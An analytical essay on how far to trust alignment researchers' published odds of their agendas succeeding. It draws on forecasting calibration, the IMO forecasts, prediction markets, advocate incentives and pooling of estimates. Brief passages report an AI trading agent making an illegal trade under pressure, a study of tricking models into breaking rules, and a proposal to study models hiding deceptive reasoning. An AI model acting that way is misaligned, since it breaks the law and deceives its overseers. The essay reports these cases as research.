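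The median forecast of a paper's chance of acceptance was 70 percent, but the conference accepted only 26 percent of submissions. More than one forecast in twenty was 100 percent. Forecasts of up to 35 percent matched the results quite well, but above that, papers with higher forecasts weren't more likely to be accepted.

The low NeurIPS forecasts were about right, which is the most encouraging finding for someone who says 10 percent. The average forecast was about 2.6 times the acceptance rate, and dividing Christiano's figure by 2.6 would give about 4 percent. But the same correction would have made the low NeurIPS forecasts less accurate.

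But the NeurIPS authors knew the base rate was about 21 percent, so an author who said 10 percent had deliberately gone below it, perhaps because of a known flaw in the paper. Christiano has no known base rate to compare his estimate with. If only 1 percent of agendas like his succeed, his 10 percent for ARC is ten times the normal rate. No NeurIPS author could have exceeded the base rate by that much, since even certainty is only about five times 21 percent. So a low estimate is reassuring only if it's low for that kind of project, and nobody knows the normal success rate for ambitious alignment research.

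Experience improved calibration a little. Authors invited to review for the conference were better calibrated than other authors, but the more senior people who oversee reviewers did no better than ordinary reviewers. Reviewing presumably shows people how often decent papers get rejected. Alignment researchers have few chances to learn how often research agendas fail, because few agendas have reached a clear outcome.

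When two co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, they also disagreed with each other about which was better roughly a third of the time. Two people at ARC might similarly give quite different odds for the same agenda, but the public hears mostly from Christiano.

Authors have been optimistic about their own papers at more than one conference. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) cites the NeurIPS result alongside an earlier survey at an engineering education conference. Rastogi and colleagues report that 75 percent of authors in that survey rated their own paper above the reviewers' average. The survey had only 60 responses over two years and measured opinions of quality rather than probabilities, so it is evidence that authors tend to be too optimistic, but not of how much they overestimate their chances.

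### Founders and planners

*Effect of the different forms of overconfidence on venture creation* reports the best-known figures on entrepreneurs, which date from 1988. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg found that 81 percent of business founders put their chance of success above 70 percent. Even if the other 19 percent had all said zero, the average estimate would have been above 56 percent. Only about half of new American businesses survive for five years.

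The comparison is rough, because founders may not define success as surviving five years, and the survival rate comes from different firms. It also has little relevance to advocates who put the odds at 10 percent. The founders are more like Leike in 2023, who said 85 percent, or Wentworth in 2021, who said better than even. Both had recently committed to the projects they were describing, and both gave odds in the range where the founders and the NeurIPS authors were least reliable.

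The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross found it in a variety of academic and everyday tasks. People were too optimistic about their own completion times but not about other people's. When predicting, they thought about how they planned to do the task rather than how long similar tasks had taken. They also explained past delays in ways that made them seem irrelevant to the next task.

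Later research is less consistent, and *Self-regulation of time* notes that researchers disagree about whether people generally underestimate or overestimate how long tasks take. But that disagreement covers short laboratory tasks as well as long projects, and an alignment agenda is much more like the clinical trials, only 13 percent of which finished on schedule, than like a task that takes a few minutes.

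This bias can greatly distort an estimate of 10 percent, because low odds often depend on finishing unusually early. Suppose an advocate thinks her idea has a one in three chance of being right. If it is right, she expects to finish between 2 and 12 years from now, with every date equally likely, and the deadline is 5 years away. That gives her a 30 percent chance of finishing in time if the idea is right, and overall odds of 10 percent. If everything takes 50 percent longer than she thinks, the range becomes 3 to 18 years. Her chance of finishing in time then drops to 13 percent and her overall odds to about 4 percent, even though the idea is just as likely to be right.

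Some advocates allow for delays, but this helps only if the allowance is about as large as the actual delays. Wentworth allowed for delays in 2021, and he later estimated that he was still working several times too slowly.

### The Mathematical Olympiad forecasts

Alignment researchers have made other forecasts that are easier to score. In the best-known pair, from a November 2021 discussion, Christiano and Yudkowsky each estimated the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, between 2022 and 2025. Christiano settled on 8 percent for gold and 4 percent for solving the hardest problem in one of those contests. Yudkowsky, who spent less time on the question, said at least 16 percent for gold.

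In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google model had solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit. The contest's graders gave it 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. An OpenAI model solved the same five problems and got the same score, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest by the rule Christiano had written down.

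| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: gold | 8% | Yes | 0.85 |
| Yudkowsky: gold | 16% | Yes | 0.71 |
| Christiano: hardest problem | 4% | No | 0.002 |

Yudkowsky did better on gold, but both men thought it unlikely, and a forecast of 50 percent would have beaten them both with a score of 0.25. When Christiano published the forecasts in February 2022, a reader opened a market on the play-money betting site Manifold. Another reader thought the market's probability of 58 percent was far too high and bet it down to 40 percent. Even then, the amateurs' forecast was much closer to the outcome than either expert's.

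Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would give Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit", because Yudkowsky's 16 percent was twice his own 8 percent. A reader who had trusted the two equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If AI had won no gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92 / 0.84). As with the failed agendas, the surprising outcome is much stronger evidence than the expected one.

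One reader thought a factor of two was far too strong for a question neither man had put much effort into. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much.

The result also depended partly on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If the fifth problem had been slightly harder, AI might have missed gold and Christiano's forecast would have looked better. In 2022, a reader who had helped select problems for a similar contest warned Christiano that his probabilities for gold and for the hardest problem were too close together. The reader thought that in some years a computer could get gold without being anywhere near able to solve the hardest problem, which is roughly what happened.

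Before the 2025 contest, in the discussion of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano promised to concede if an AI built before 15 July answered enough questions fully correctly to earn gold. Google's result seems to meet those terms. His explanation of why his estimate was so low is more informative than the score. He recalled that he first thought in 2021 that gold by 2025 was totally out of reach, then raised his estimate to 8 percent within a week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. He blamed a habit of overestimating how hard tasks are in one's own field, and thought that wanting to be consistent had kept his final figure down. He also said that AI had progressed in mathematics about as fast as in the fastest tenth of the outcomes he had imagined.

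Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, had made a similar mistake. In 2021 his doctoral supervisor asked him to forecast how well AI would do at mathematics by July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30 percent on a much easier set of problems, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Four years later he announced that a model he had helped build had earned a gold medal. Experts can also be too pessimistic about their own field, and Christiano could be making the same mistake about explaining neural networks.

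He made a third forecast in 2022, with less thought, giving perhaps a 20 percent chance of a bronze or silver medal. In 2024 Google's systems reached the silver standard, but they ran for two to three days and needed people to translate the problems first. Whether the forecast came true depends on whether the contest's time limit applies, so even a forecast about a contest with published rules can be hard to judge.

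### Does skill at other forecasts carry over?

*Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts of the results of 100 research projects posted between 2020 and 2024, of which 66 had results. People who were accurate about one study were usually more accurate about others. Expertise in the field didn't help, and people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. On this evidence, a long public record of accurate forecasts would be a better reason to trust an advocate's estimate than a reputation in alignment.

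But those people had usually been forecasting other people's research. If Buehler and colleagues are right that people misjudge their own completion times but not other people's, a forecaster could have an excellent record on AI progress and still be too hopeful about finishing her own project. A good record shows that she can weigh evidence, which is necessary for judging an agenda, but she may still be tempted to believe in her own.

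The Olympiad provides only a short record, with two scored forecasts from Christiano and one from Yudkowsky. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano also says that his 2016 essay on how powerful AI might work now reads like a good description of 2026. That is impressive if true, but the passage he quotes gives no probabilities, and he is judging its accuracy himself.

The Olympiad result should therefore hardly change anyone's view of the 10 percent estimate directly. It is more relevant to the deadline. Christiano expected slower progress in mathematics than occurred, and an advocate who underestimates how fast AI improves will also overestimate the time left unless he corrects for the error. By 2026, Christiano had plenty of reason to do so.

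### The market on ARC's research

Prediction markets might avoid the problem of advocates judging themselves, since traders with no stake in the research can bet against an inflated number. Manifold has a market on ARC's work, *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?*, which closes on 1 January 2027. In September 2025 it stood at 26 percent, with five traders and 51 units of play money. In a market that small, the figure is little more than the opinion of a few people, and one more trader could have changed it a lot.

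Besides the routes to a yes that involve eliciting latent knowledge, follow-on work or a statement from Christiano, the question lists two others:

- ARC's ideas lead to a technique for checking machine-learning models that is the best available "in some important respect".
- ARC succeeds in formalising its arguments, and a large AI company says publicly that the theory is central to some part of its research.

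The question also includes an example of a clear no, in which ARC produces a method for spotting anomalies that works on toy examples but can't find hidden faults planted in Llama 2, a language model from 2023.

These criteria are hard to apply to ARC's results. ARC says it has developed "relatively general" methods that estimate some quantities as well as sampling does, including for certain random networks. A generous judge could call these methods the best available technique in an important respect, though a strict one would object that they work on networks nobody uses and that ARC can't yet explain even simple trained networks. The strict reading seems closer to what the question was meant to measure, so the market should probably resolve to no unless Christiano announces that the research has already advanced alignment substantially.

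The last route is odd because it lets the person whose optimism a reader might want to check settle the question with a sentence. The market's creator saw that the answer would be a matter of judgement and promised not to bet. That removes a motive to resolve the market unfairly, but traders still have to guess how the creator will interpret words such as "substantial". If they expect a generous interpretation, the price rises without anyone becoming more hopeful about ARC.

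A wrong price on a question that won't resolve for years can also last a long time. The reader who bet down the Olympiad market complained that the bet would mostly tie up money for years, and another reader replied that traders do better on questions that resolve sooner.

A narrower market on the same research worked better. In Manifold's *Will the problem of heuristic arguments still be an open problem*, 17 traders bet on whether anyone would find a method that accepts sound informal arguments of the kind ARC studies and rejects spurious ones. The market resolved in January 2026, after Jacob Hilton of ARC confirmed that the problem was still unsolved. A trader still had to ask what would count as a solution. The creator said that a method might not count if it worked only for finite objects such as circuits, or if it handled more general statements but did so slowly. A method that handled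 them efficiently would definitely count.

Because the market's question was so precise, it did not change when ARC's goals did. The creator said that the problem would remain open even if Christiano decided it was no longer worth pursuing. In 2025, ARC turned to the more concrete goal of matching sampling. The market was right that nobody had solved the old problem, but that is only weak evidence about ARC's chance of achieving its present goals.

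Some people in AI safety now use markets on much smaller projects. *AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes a plan to use a market on each research proposal to help choose between them. One proposal was to test whether the order of training steps affects how often models hide deceptive reasoning. Projects like this can produce a result fairly quickly, so people who bet on them should learn from their mistakes much sooner than people who bet on a solution to alignment.

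### Tallying the advocates' own milestones

An agenda's milestones are due before its final result, so they allow an earlier check. Below is the status of each milestone for which advocates have set a date.

| Advocate | Milestone | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Efficient algorithms for finding abstractions | Mid-2022 | Missed |
| Wentworth | A roadmap and tools for the field | About now | Not in sight at the end of 2025 |
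| Dalrymple | First experiments | Third quarter of 2023 | Mostly missed |
| Dalrymple | AI companies agree to invest together | 2025, or 2028 at the latest | No sign of an agreement |
| Dalrymple | Useful tools from Safeguarded AI | End of 2027 | On schedule in July 2026 |
| Leike | Know how to align an automated researcher | Mid-2025 | Team closed in 2024 |
| Leike | Automated researcher mostly finished | Mid-2026 | Team closed, but AI agents elsewhere do part of the job |
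| Leike | Core problems of superintelligence alignment solved | Mid-2027 | Team closed in 2024 |
| Christiano | Probably know if ARC's bet has failed | February to August 2027 | Not yet due |

No advocate has clearly met one of these dates. Only 13 percent of the clinical trials finished on time, but many trials still produced a useful treatment. Missed milestones are strong evidence that a timetable was too optimistic, but much weaker evidence that the idea is wrong. This distinction may not matter much for alignment research, because a correct theory that arrives after superhuman AI counts as a failure.

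The table is also unfair to some advocates. Dalrymple's early dates assumed that everything would go as fast as possible. Kosoy and Gao have set no such dates, so they can't miss any, and counting misses would favour the advocates who made the fewest dated predictions.

We can't judge Leike's method from his three rows, because OpenAI closed the team before any of the dates arrived. A score can easily hide this. Manifold's question *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* had 163 traders and was set to run until 2027, but it resolved to no on 17 May, presumably in 2024, when the team closed. Traders who bet on no because they thought the research was hopeless won the same amount as those who expected OpenAI to lose patience.

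None of the milestones came with a probability, so they can't test calibration. An advocate who privately gave each date a 30 percent chance should expect to miss most of them. Adding probabilities would cost little and would make advocates much easier to check. Suppose someone lists twenty steps for the next two years, gives each a 70 percent chance, and completes eight. That result favours a critic who gave each step 40 percent by a factor of

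(0.4 / 0.7)^8 × (0.6 / 0.3)^12 ≈ 47

This is about five times as strong as the evidence from thirty failed agendas, and it would arrive in two years. The true figure would be lower, because steps in one project tend to succeed or fail together. But the forecasts would be about the advocate's own research, unlike the Olympiad forecasts. ARC already has suitable candidates, such as explaining the small trained networks in AlgZoo. Christiano could also replace his "significant probability" of recognising failure by August 2027 with a number.

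## Allowing for the interests of the person giving the number

People tend to be too hopeful about their own projects, even when nothing depends on what they say. The number an advocate gives for an alignment agenda may affect, among other things, how much money the agenda gets and who comes to work on it. Some of the advocate's interests favour a high number and others a low one.

### Reasons to give a high number

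Money is the most obvious reason to exaggerate. A donor choosing between two similar proposals will probably prefer the one that is more likely to work, and she usually can't check the odds herself. An advocate who says 20 percent when a rival says 10 gains an immediate advantage. Any damage to the advocate from exaggerating comes years later, if at all, because these forecasts are hard to score.

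Hiring works similarly, except that recruits give up other jobs instead of money. The team's leader then has to keep them, even though theoretical research can go a long time without visible results. A leader who announces that the odds of success have halved may lose the people who could have improved those odds, so even an honest leader has a reason to delay bad news.

Years already spent on an agenda can also affect the estimate. If someone who has worked on an idea for a decade lowers her estimate of its chance of success to 1 percent, she may have to accept that she would have done more good elsewhere. This pressure may affect her private estimate as well as her public one.

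Advocates may also hear too little criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how young researchers can train, find funding and publish entirely within the field. Criticising an agenda there could mean criticising a friend or a future employer. One writer admits in *What just happened?* to downvoting someone's post, probably out of fear that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. This is one person's recollection, and it concerns a company rather than an agenda's chance of success.

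### Reasons to give a low number

A researcher who gives low odds is easier to forgive if the work fails. If ARC misses its most ambitious goals, nobody can accuse Christiano of having promised success, whereas someone who had put the odds at 85 percent would have more to explain. Low odds also sound modest, which appeals to readers who distrust confident claims about the future.

Some funders want long shots. ARIA exists to fund high-risk research, and such a funder might tell an applicant who called success nearly certain that somebody else should pay for the work. An advocate who cared only about making a good impression would therefore choose a number high enough to be worth funding and low enough to excuse failure, such as ten percent. There's no sign that Christiano chose his figure this way, but someone trying to raise money could have given the same number as an honest forecaster.

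Pessimism about alignment research also helps anyone who wants to halt AI development, so MIRI has an interest in promoting that pessimism now that it has turned to policy. However, Yudkowsky announced his despair about alignment two years before MIRI published its new strategy, so MIRI doesn't seem to have invented the pessimism to justify its policy work.

Advocates may also understate the chances of rival agendas. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gave alignment by default about a 10 percent chance of working, and suggested that this was arguably still better than the chances of many elaborate proposals, including a family of schemes based on Christiano's ideas. He later gave his own plan better than even odds. Self-interest could explain this gap, but so could honest disagreement, since Wentworth probably wouldn't have chosen his own programme if he had thought Christiano's was better.

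An advocate can also exaggerate the problem without exaggerating her plan's chance of success. For a backup plan, raising the stated chance that existing methods fail from 15 to 30 percent helps the case for funding as much as raising the plan's stated chance of success from 10 to 20 percent. Anyone looking for exaggeration should therefore check both estimates.

### Who becomes an advocate

Advocates' figures would tend to be high even if every advocate were sincere and had nothing to gain. Suppose ten researchers know enough to judge an agenda, and they put its chance of success at 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10 and 15 percent. The average is 5 percent. If people join only when they think the chance is at least 10 percent, two of the ten join, and their average is 12.5 percent. If the whole group's average is right, the advocates' average is two and a half times too high, while the average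 of the eight who stay out, about 3 percent, is too low.

The two who joined might be right, perhaps because they studied the agenda more closely. But closer study can also make people more doubtful. Matolcsi worked at ARC for over a year and left very sceptical. When someone like that leaves, the average estimate among those who remain rises, even though the only change is that a well-informed person has become more doubtful.

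Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, found a similar filter among psychologists who evaluate defendants for American courts. Neal asked 206 of them, all working in places with the death penalty, whether they would take a capital case for the defence, the prosecution or the court. The 18 who would work for the defence but not the prosecution rated their support for the death penalty at 2.0 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 3.3 among the 140 who would work for any of the three. Nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence. Choosing a research agenda is a much bigger commitment than taking a case, so prior opinions probably matter at least as much there.

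People may leave alignment research if they decide that existing methods are good enough or that no research can succeed in time. Those who stay tend to think that existing methods might fail and that their own might work, and together these beliefs make an ambitious agenda look valuable.

### Evidence from grants, courts and debates

Many researchers admit to exaggerating in grant applications. For *Questionable research practices in competitive grant funding*, Conix, De Peuter and colleagues (2023) received 704 responses to a survey sent out by the main research funder in Flanders. Respondents rated how often they had done various questionable things in the previous ten years, from 1 (never) to 7 (almost always). The most common was overstating confidence in a proposal's predictions. About 75 percent answered 2 or more for this, and 28 percent answered 4 or more.

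The true figures could be higher, since the survey described these practices to respondents as questionable. Respondents also chose whether to take part, and most were in Europe. People who admitted to more questionable practices overall didn't report winning more grants, but Conix and colleagues didn't test exaggeration separately.

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, found signs that promoting an idea helps to get it funded. They counted how often 139 promotional words, such as "revolutionary", appeared in 11,535 medical grant applications to a Danish foundation and the US National Institutes of Health. After allowing for the applicants' records, the estimated chance of funding at the foundation was 14 percent for applications with the fewest such words and 22 percent for those with the most. But applicants with better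 ideas may describe them more enthusiastically, so the words themselves may not have won the money. The average difference was also tiny, with promotional words making up 1.02 percent of funded applications and 0.98 percent of rejected ones, or about one extra word in a typical proposal of 2,800 words.

Neither study shows whether people come to believe their own exaggerations. A better test is to give similar people different interests and see whether their judgements diverge. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) did this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files, telling some that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations.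 With a difference that large, a randomly chosen expert from the prosecution group would give a higher score than one from the defence group about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups didn't differ.

*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports that the effect was stronger on the less standardised of the two scoring systems. That is a bad sign for estimates of alignment's chances, which have no scoring system. Otzipka and Volbert's own experiment found a milder effect. They gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told each which side had hired them. This didn't significantly change how credible they rated the child's statement, but those hired by the defence put more emphasis on evidence against it. Asking people to compare competing hypotheses in a structured table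 didn't help. An advocate of alignment research could similarly give a fair number but support it with a one-sided list of reasons.

Debating competitions provide the cleanest evidence that people persuade themselves. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters whom organisers had randomly assigned to argue for or against a motion. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides differed by about 7 percentage points in how likely they thought facts favouring the motion were to be true, and by about 6 points in how likely they thought the proposing side was to win most of the other debates. Neither hearing the other side's arguments for an hour nor raising the prize for accurate answers from 5 to 50 euros removed these gaps. More experienced debaters were less biased about the facts, but just as biased about the strength of their side.

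These effects are fairly small. If each side started at 50 percent and moved 3.5 points, its odds changed by a factor of about 1.15, which would turn an honest estimate of 10 percent into about 11. But Schwardmann and colleagues found that the average effect in laboratory studies of self-persuasion is nearly five times as large. A shift of 17 points from 50 percent doubles the odds, which would turn 10 percent into about 18. Nobody knows which size is closer to the effect on someone who spends years arguing for an agenda she chose herself.

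There seems to be no direct evidence on whether alignment researchers' interests affect the odds they give. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* argues that bias makes people anywhere from slightly to greatly overconfident in their beliefs about alignment, and that the field overlooks this despite caring about truth. This is the opinion of someone who follows the field, and it isn't based on measurements. It would be easy to design a useful study that compares the odds researchers give in an anonymous survey with what the same researchers tell funders.

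### Christiano's 10 percent as a recruiter's number

Christiano gave his 10 percent in a post that advertises two jobs at ARC and strongly recommends working there to anyone who cares about AI safety. Shaping the number to attract applicants would have made it high, but it is low compared with what business founders say about their own chances. The post also includes things a recruiter might prefer to leave out, such as the significant probability that ARC will find out within a year that it has failed. But many of his readers know the field well and wouldn't have believed 60 percent, so even an unscrupulous recruiter might have stopped at 10 or 20.

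Christiano's comparisons are closer to what someone with that interest would say. He writes that the safety community undervalues this type of work, that ARC's approach is the most promising single backup plan, and that very few other options compete with spending the next few years there. These claims matter at least as much as the 10 percent to someone choosing between jobs, and they are harder to check because he gives no odds for the alternatives. He passed up other work to lead ARC, which suggests that he believes what he wrote, though he would have made the same choice if he sincerely overrated ARC.

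### Shlegeris on defending a plan

In 2023, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave a talk about how a company might align very powerful AI if it had to do so soon. He later regretted that his attitude to the risks had been "way too blasé". He thought there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover if companies followed a plan of this kind and deployed such AI within ten years. On reflection, he considered it totally unacceptable for companies to impose that much risk on the world.

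He gave two main reasons for having lost sight of this. His own estimate had once been much higher, so 10 to 20 percent felt low. He also spent a lot of time arguing with people who were far more pessimistic, so he naturally ended up arguing that a plan was more likely to work than they thought.

That role should make someone overrate a plan, and Shlegeris's account partly fits. He took back his relaxed attitude, but he didn't say that the pressure had distorted the 10 to 20 percent figure. Similarly, Otzipka and Volbert found that the side people were on affected what they emphasised but not their overall rating. An advocate's bias may also depend on whom they usually argue with. Someone who spends all week debating optimists about a plan could easily start to underrate it.

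### Garriga-Alonso's decision to leave

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at Redwood Research and the safety organisation FAR.AI, argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* that current tools "will probably suffice". One example he gives is an experiment in which an AI trading agent made an illegal trade after its managers pressured it. The agent almost never did this when its instructions strongly discouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the model had been trying to do what it thought its managers wanted. He says he is fairly, but not fully, convinced by his overall argument.

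He warns that people working on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger, because that makes them feel important and keeps their jobs secure. We would therefore expect a paid safety researcher to say that much more research is needed. Garriga-Alonso concluded the opposite and, as Transformer reports, quit his job, so his view deserves more weight than the same view from a company selling AI. But now that he has left, he has a reason to go on believing that alignment is easy, because if it turns out to be hard, he will have quit at the wrong time.

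Garriga-Alonso also considers the incentive when deciding which evidence to trust. FAR.AI studied whether larger models are harder to trick into breaking their rules and found no consistent improvement without special safety training, though defenders might gain the advantage in the long run. He calls this result "basically a wash" and trusts it partly because safety researchers are unlikely to be biased against finding problems.

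The same reasoning doesn't settle his disagreement with Leike and Hubinger, who think the hardest part of alignment is still ahead. As alignment researchers, they have the interest he describes. But they also work for Anthropic, which would probably find it easier to sell its models if people thought alignment was solved. Their interests could bias them either way, so the only way to judge their view is to look at their reasons.

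### How much to discount an interested estimate

An advocate's interest makes her estimate weaker evidence, because she might have given the same number even if the agenda were poor, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. Suppose a reader thinks an agenda is equally likely to be promising or poor, and then hears someone give it a 10 percent chance of success. How much the reader learns depends on how likely the speaker was to give that number in each case.

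| Speaker | Chance of saying 10% if the agenda is promising | Chance of saying 10% if it is poor | Reader's new estimate that it is promising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no stake | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Advocate | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Advocate who would say it regardless | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Even in the last row, the reader only returns to her earlier estimate. The statement would count against the agenda only if she thought the advocate was more likely to say 10 percent about a poor agenda than about a promising one. She might think so if she expected a higher number. If a fundraiser had a strong incentive to say 50 percent but said 10, the true odds may well be no higher than 10.

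Several signs can help to distinguish an honest estimate from one that the speaker's interests have shaped:

- The speaker says something that hurts their own case. Nanda did so when he gave up on the most ambitious goal of interpretability. It's important to check which interest a statement hurts, though. Anthropic writes on its alignment blog that researchers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time. This is awkward for a company that builds AI, but helpful to a team that wants more resources for alignment.
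- The speaker gives different audiences the same figure. A funder, a possible recruit and a sceptical colleague each create different pressures, so a number that stays the same for all three is probably sincere. ARC could make this easy to check by publishing the odds it gives to funders.
- The speaker is willing to bet. Someone who believes in a 10 percent chance should be happy to pay $9 for a ticket that pays $100 if the agenda succeeds. The stakes have to be large enough to hurt, since losing $1,000 would be cheap advertising for a project that raises millions.
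- The speaker lowers the estimate after bad news. Wentworth reported that he was working three to four times too slowly, which is a good sign, although he doesn't seem to have published new odds for his plan. Christiano will face a similar test if ARC still can't explain its smallest trained networks by August 2027.

These signs are more useful for spotting people who don't believe their own numbers than people who have persuaded themselves. The debaters, for example, had money at stake and were still biased. None of the signs corrects for self-selection, because a sincere optimist would pass every test. To correct for it, a funder has to ask other people, such as researchers who considered joining the agenda and chose something else, or who joined and then left. Self-selection will tend to make them too pessimistic, just as it tends to make advocates too optimistic, so the funder needs to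 hear from both.

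## Arriving at a figure to act on

Someone who has to fund an agenda, join it or report on it usually hears the advocate's number first. That number may reflect the advocate's interests or the usual optimism about one's own work, but knowing this doesn't supply a better one. A workable procedure is:

1. Write down one success event, with its deadline and conditions, and restate every estimate as the probability of that event.
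2. Get one estimate from the record of similar projects and another from an informed critic.
3. Combine the three.
4. Check whether the decision would change between the lowest estimate and the highest.
5. Write down what would change the number, and when to look at it again.

This won't make the number precise, but it often shows that the decision doesn't need a precise one.

### Three estimates of one event

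The numbers in this example are invented. The leader of a research agenda asks for a grant and says her method has a 25 percent chance of working. The funder wants to know the chance that the grant leads to a tool that works on the most capable models by the end of 2031. When asked, she says that if the method works, it has a 40 percent chance of being ready by then, so her estimate for the funder's question is 10 percent (0.25 × 0.4). A critic who knows the research gives the method a 5 percent chance of ever working and, if it does, a 20 percent chance of being ready by 2031, for an estimate of 1 percent. The two differ by a factor of five on whether the method will ever work and by a factor of ten on the funder's question.

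For an outside estimate, the funder looks for past programmes that took on similarly hard problems with a similar amount of time. He finds 30, and none succeeded. Zero would be too confident, so he uses Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

(0 + 1) / (30 + 2) ≈ 3%

The rule gives 8 percent with 10 failures and 1 percent with 100, so the figure depends heavily on which programmes he counts as similar.

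He could also ask an AI forecaster. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes these as leading models inside a program that guides them through a long research process. They are cheap. In *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, a case study from summer 2026, FutureSearch ran its forecaster on 18 AI safety proposals at three funding levels each, for $57 in total. But a second opinion is worth having here too. FutureSearch's forecaster gave one project an 11 percent chance of being taken up without the donor's money, while an ordinary Claude agent with the same instructions gave it 28 percent, partly because the agent found favourable evidence that the forecaster had missed.

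### Combining them

One common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Convert each estimate to odds | 0.10/0.90, 0.03/0.97, 0.01/0.99 | 0.1111, 0.0309, 0.0101 |
| Multiply the odds | 0.1111 × 0.0309 × 0.0101 | 0.0000347 |
| Take the cube root | | 0.0326 |
| Convert back to a probability | 0.0326 / 1.0326 | 3.2% |

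The plain average of 10, 3 and 1 is 4.7 percent.

The plain average is right when one of the three views is correct, the others add no information, and the funder can't tell which one is correct. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the average on these grounds, and Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, reach the same result for estimates that describe alternative cases. For example, the advocate and the critic may hold rival theories of how neural networks work that imply different chances of success.

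The geometric mean makes more sense when all three have looked at much the same evidence and each has misread it somewhat. An estimate near zero has far more room to be too high than too low, so errors tend to raise the plain average. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* describes this effect and says it arguably doesn't occur when people average the log odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.

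The geometric mean is also more sensitive to very low estimates, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents as taking experts seriously when they give low probabilities. If the critic says one in a million instead of 1 percent, the geometric mean falls from 3.2 to 0.15 percent, while the average falls only from 4.7 to 4.3 percent. The average is far too high if the critic has found a fatal flaw in the method, but if the critic is exaggerating, using the geometric mean lets one careless estimate all but rule out the grant. One reply to the defence of averaging gives the example of nine people who think a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth who thinks it has a 1 in 10 chance. Their average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain.

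Another objection to the geometric mean of odds is that its results may not add up to 100 percent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give a different event 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. The combined estimate for every event is then 32.5 percent, for a total of 97.5 percent. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the figure for one event depends on whether anyone asked about the others. A funder can mostly avoid this problem by combining estimates only for the event he will act on.

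Several people in that discussion reported that the geometric mean or the median had been more accurate than the average on real forecasting questions. Those questions had known outcomes and usually many forecasters, so this is only modest evidence about how to combine three opinions on something unlikely. It seems best to calculate both figures, which here differ by a factor of about 1.5, much less than the tenfold gap between the advocate and the critic.

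### When the three views overlap

Both calculations treat the three views as separate, but the critic may have arrived at 1 percent partly by thinking about the same 30 failures. In that case the funder has counted the record twice. He can see how much this matters by giving each view double weight in turn. For the geometric mean, that means including its odds twice in the product and taking the fourth root.

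| View with double weight | Geometric mean of odds | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| Advocate | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Outside record | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| Critic | 2.4% | 3.8% |

Counting the estimate from the record twice hardly changes the geometric mean, because that estimate is already near the middle. Counting the advocate's or the critic's estimate twice changes the mean more, but it stays between 2 and 5 percent.

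Shared evidence matters much more when people agree. Suppose two researchers both started from the 3 percent record and both now say 10. If they read the same papers, the second opinion adds nothing and the funder's estimate should stay at 10 percent. If each has found separate evidence, Tammet and colleagues show that the funder should apply both adjustments to the starting odds. Going from 3 to 10 percent multiplies the odds by about 3.6, and doing it twice gives odds of 0.0309 × 3.6 × 3.6 ≈ 0.40, or a probability of 29 percent. Two people in a field as small as alignment theory probably share most of their evidence, so the estimate should be much closer to 10 percent than to 29.

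The same method gives 3.5 percent for the original example if the advocate and the critic each added separate evidence to the record. Their adjustments nearly cancel, so the result is close to the geometric mean. In general, though, the geometric mean is too cautious when the evidence is separate. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, consider two people who each toss the same coin 100 times. Pooling their opinions about its bias with a geometric mean leaves them only as confident as 100 tosses would justify, although together they have seen 200.

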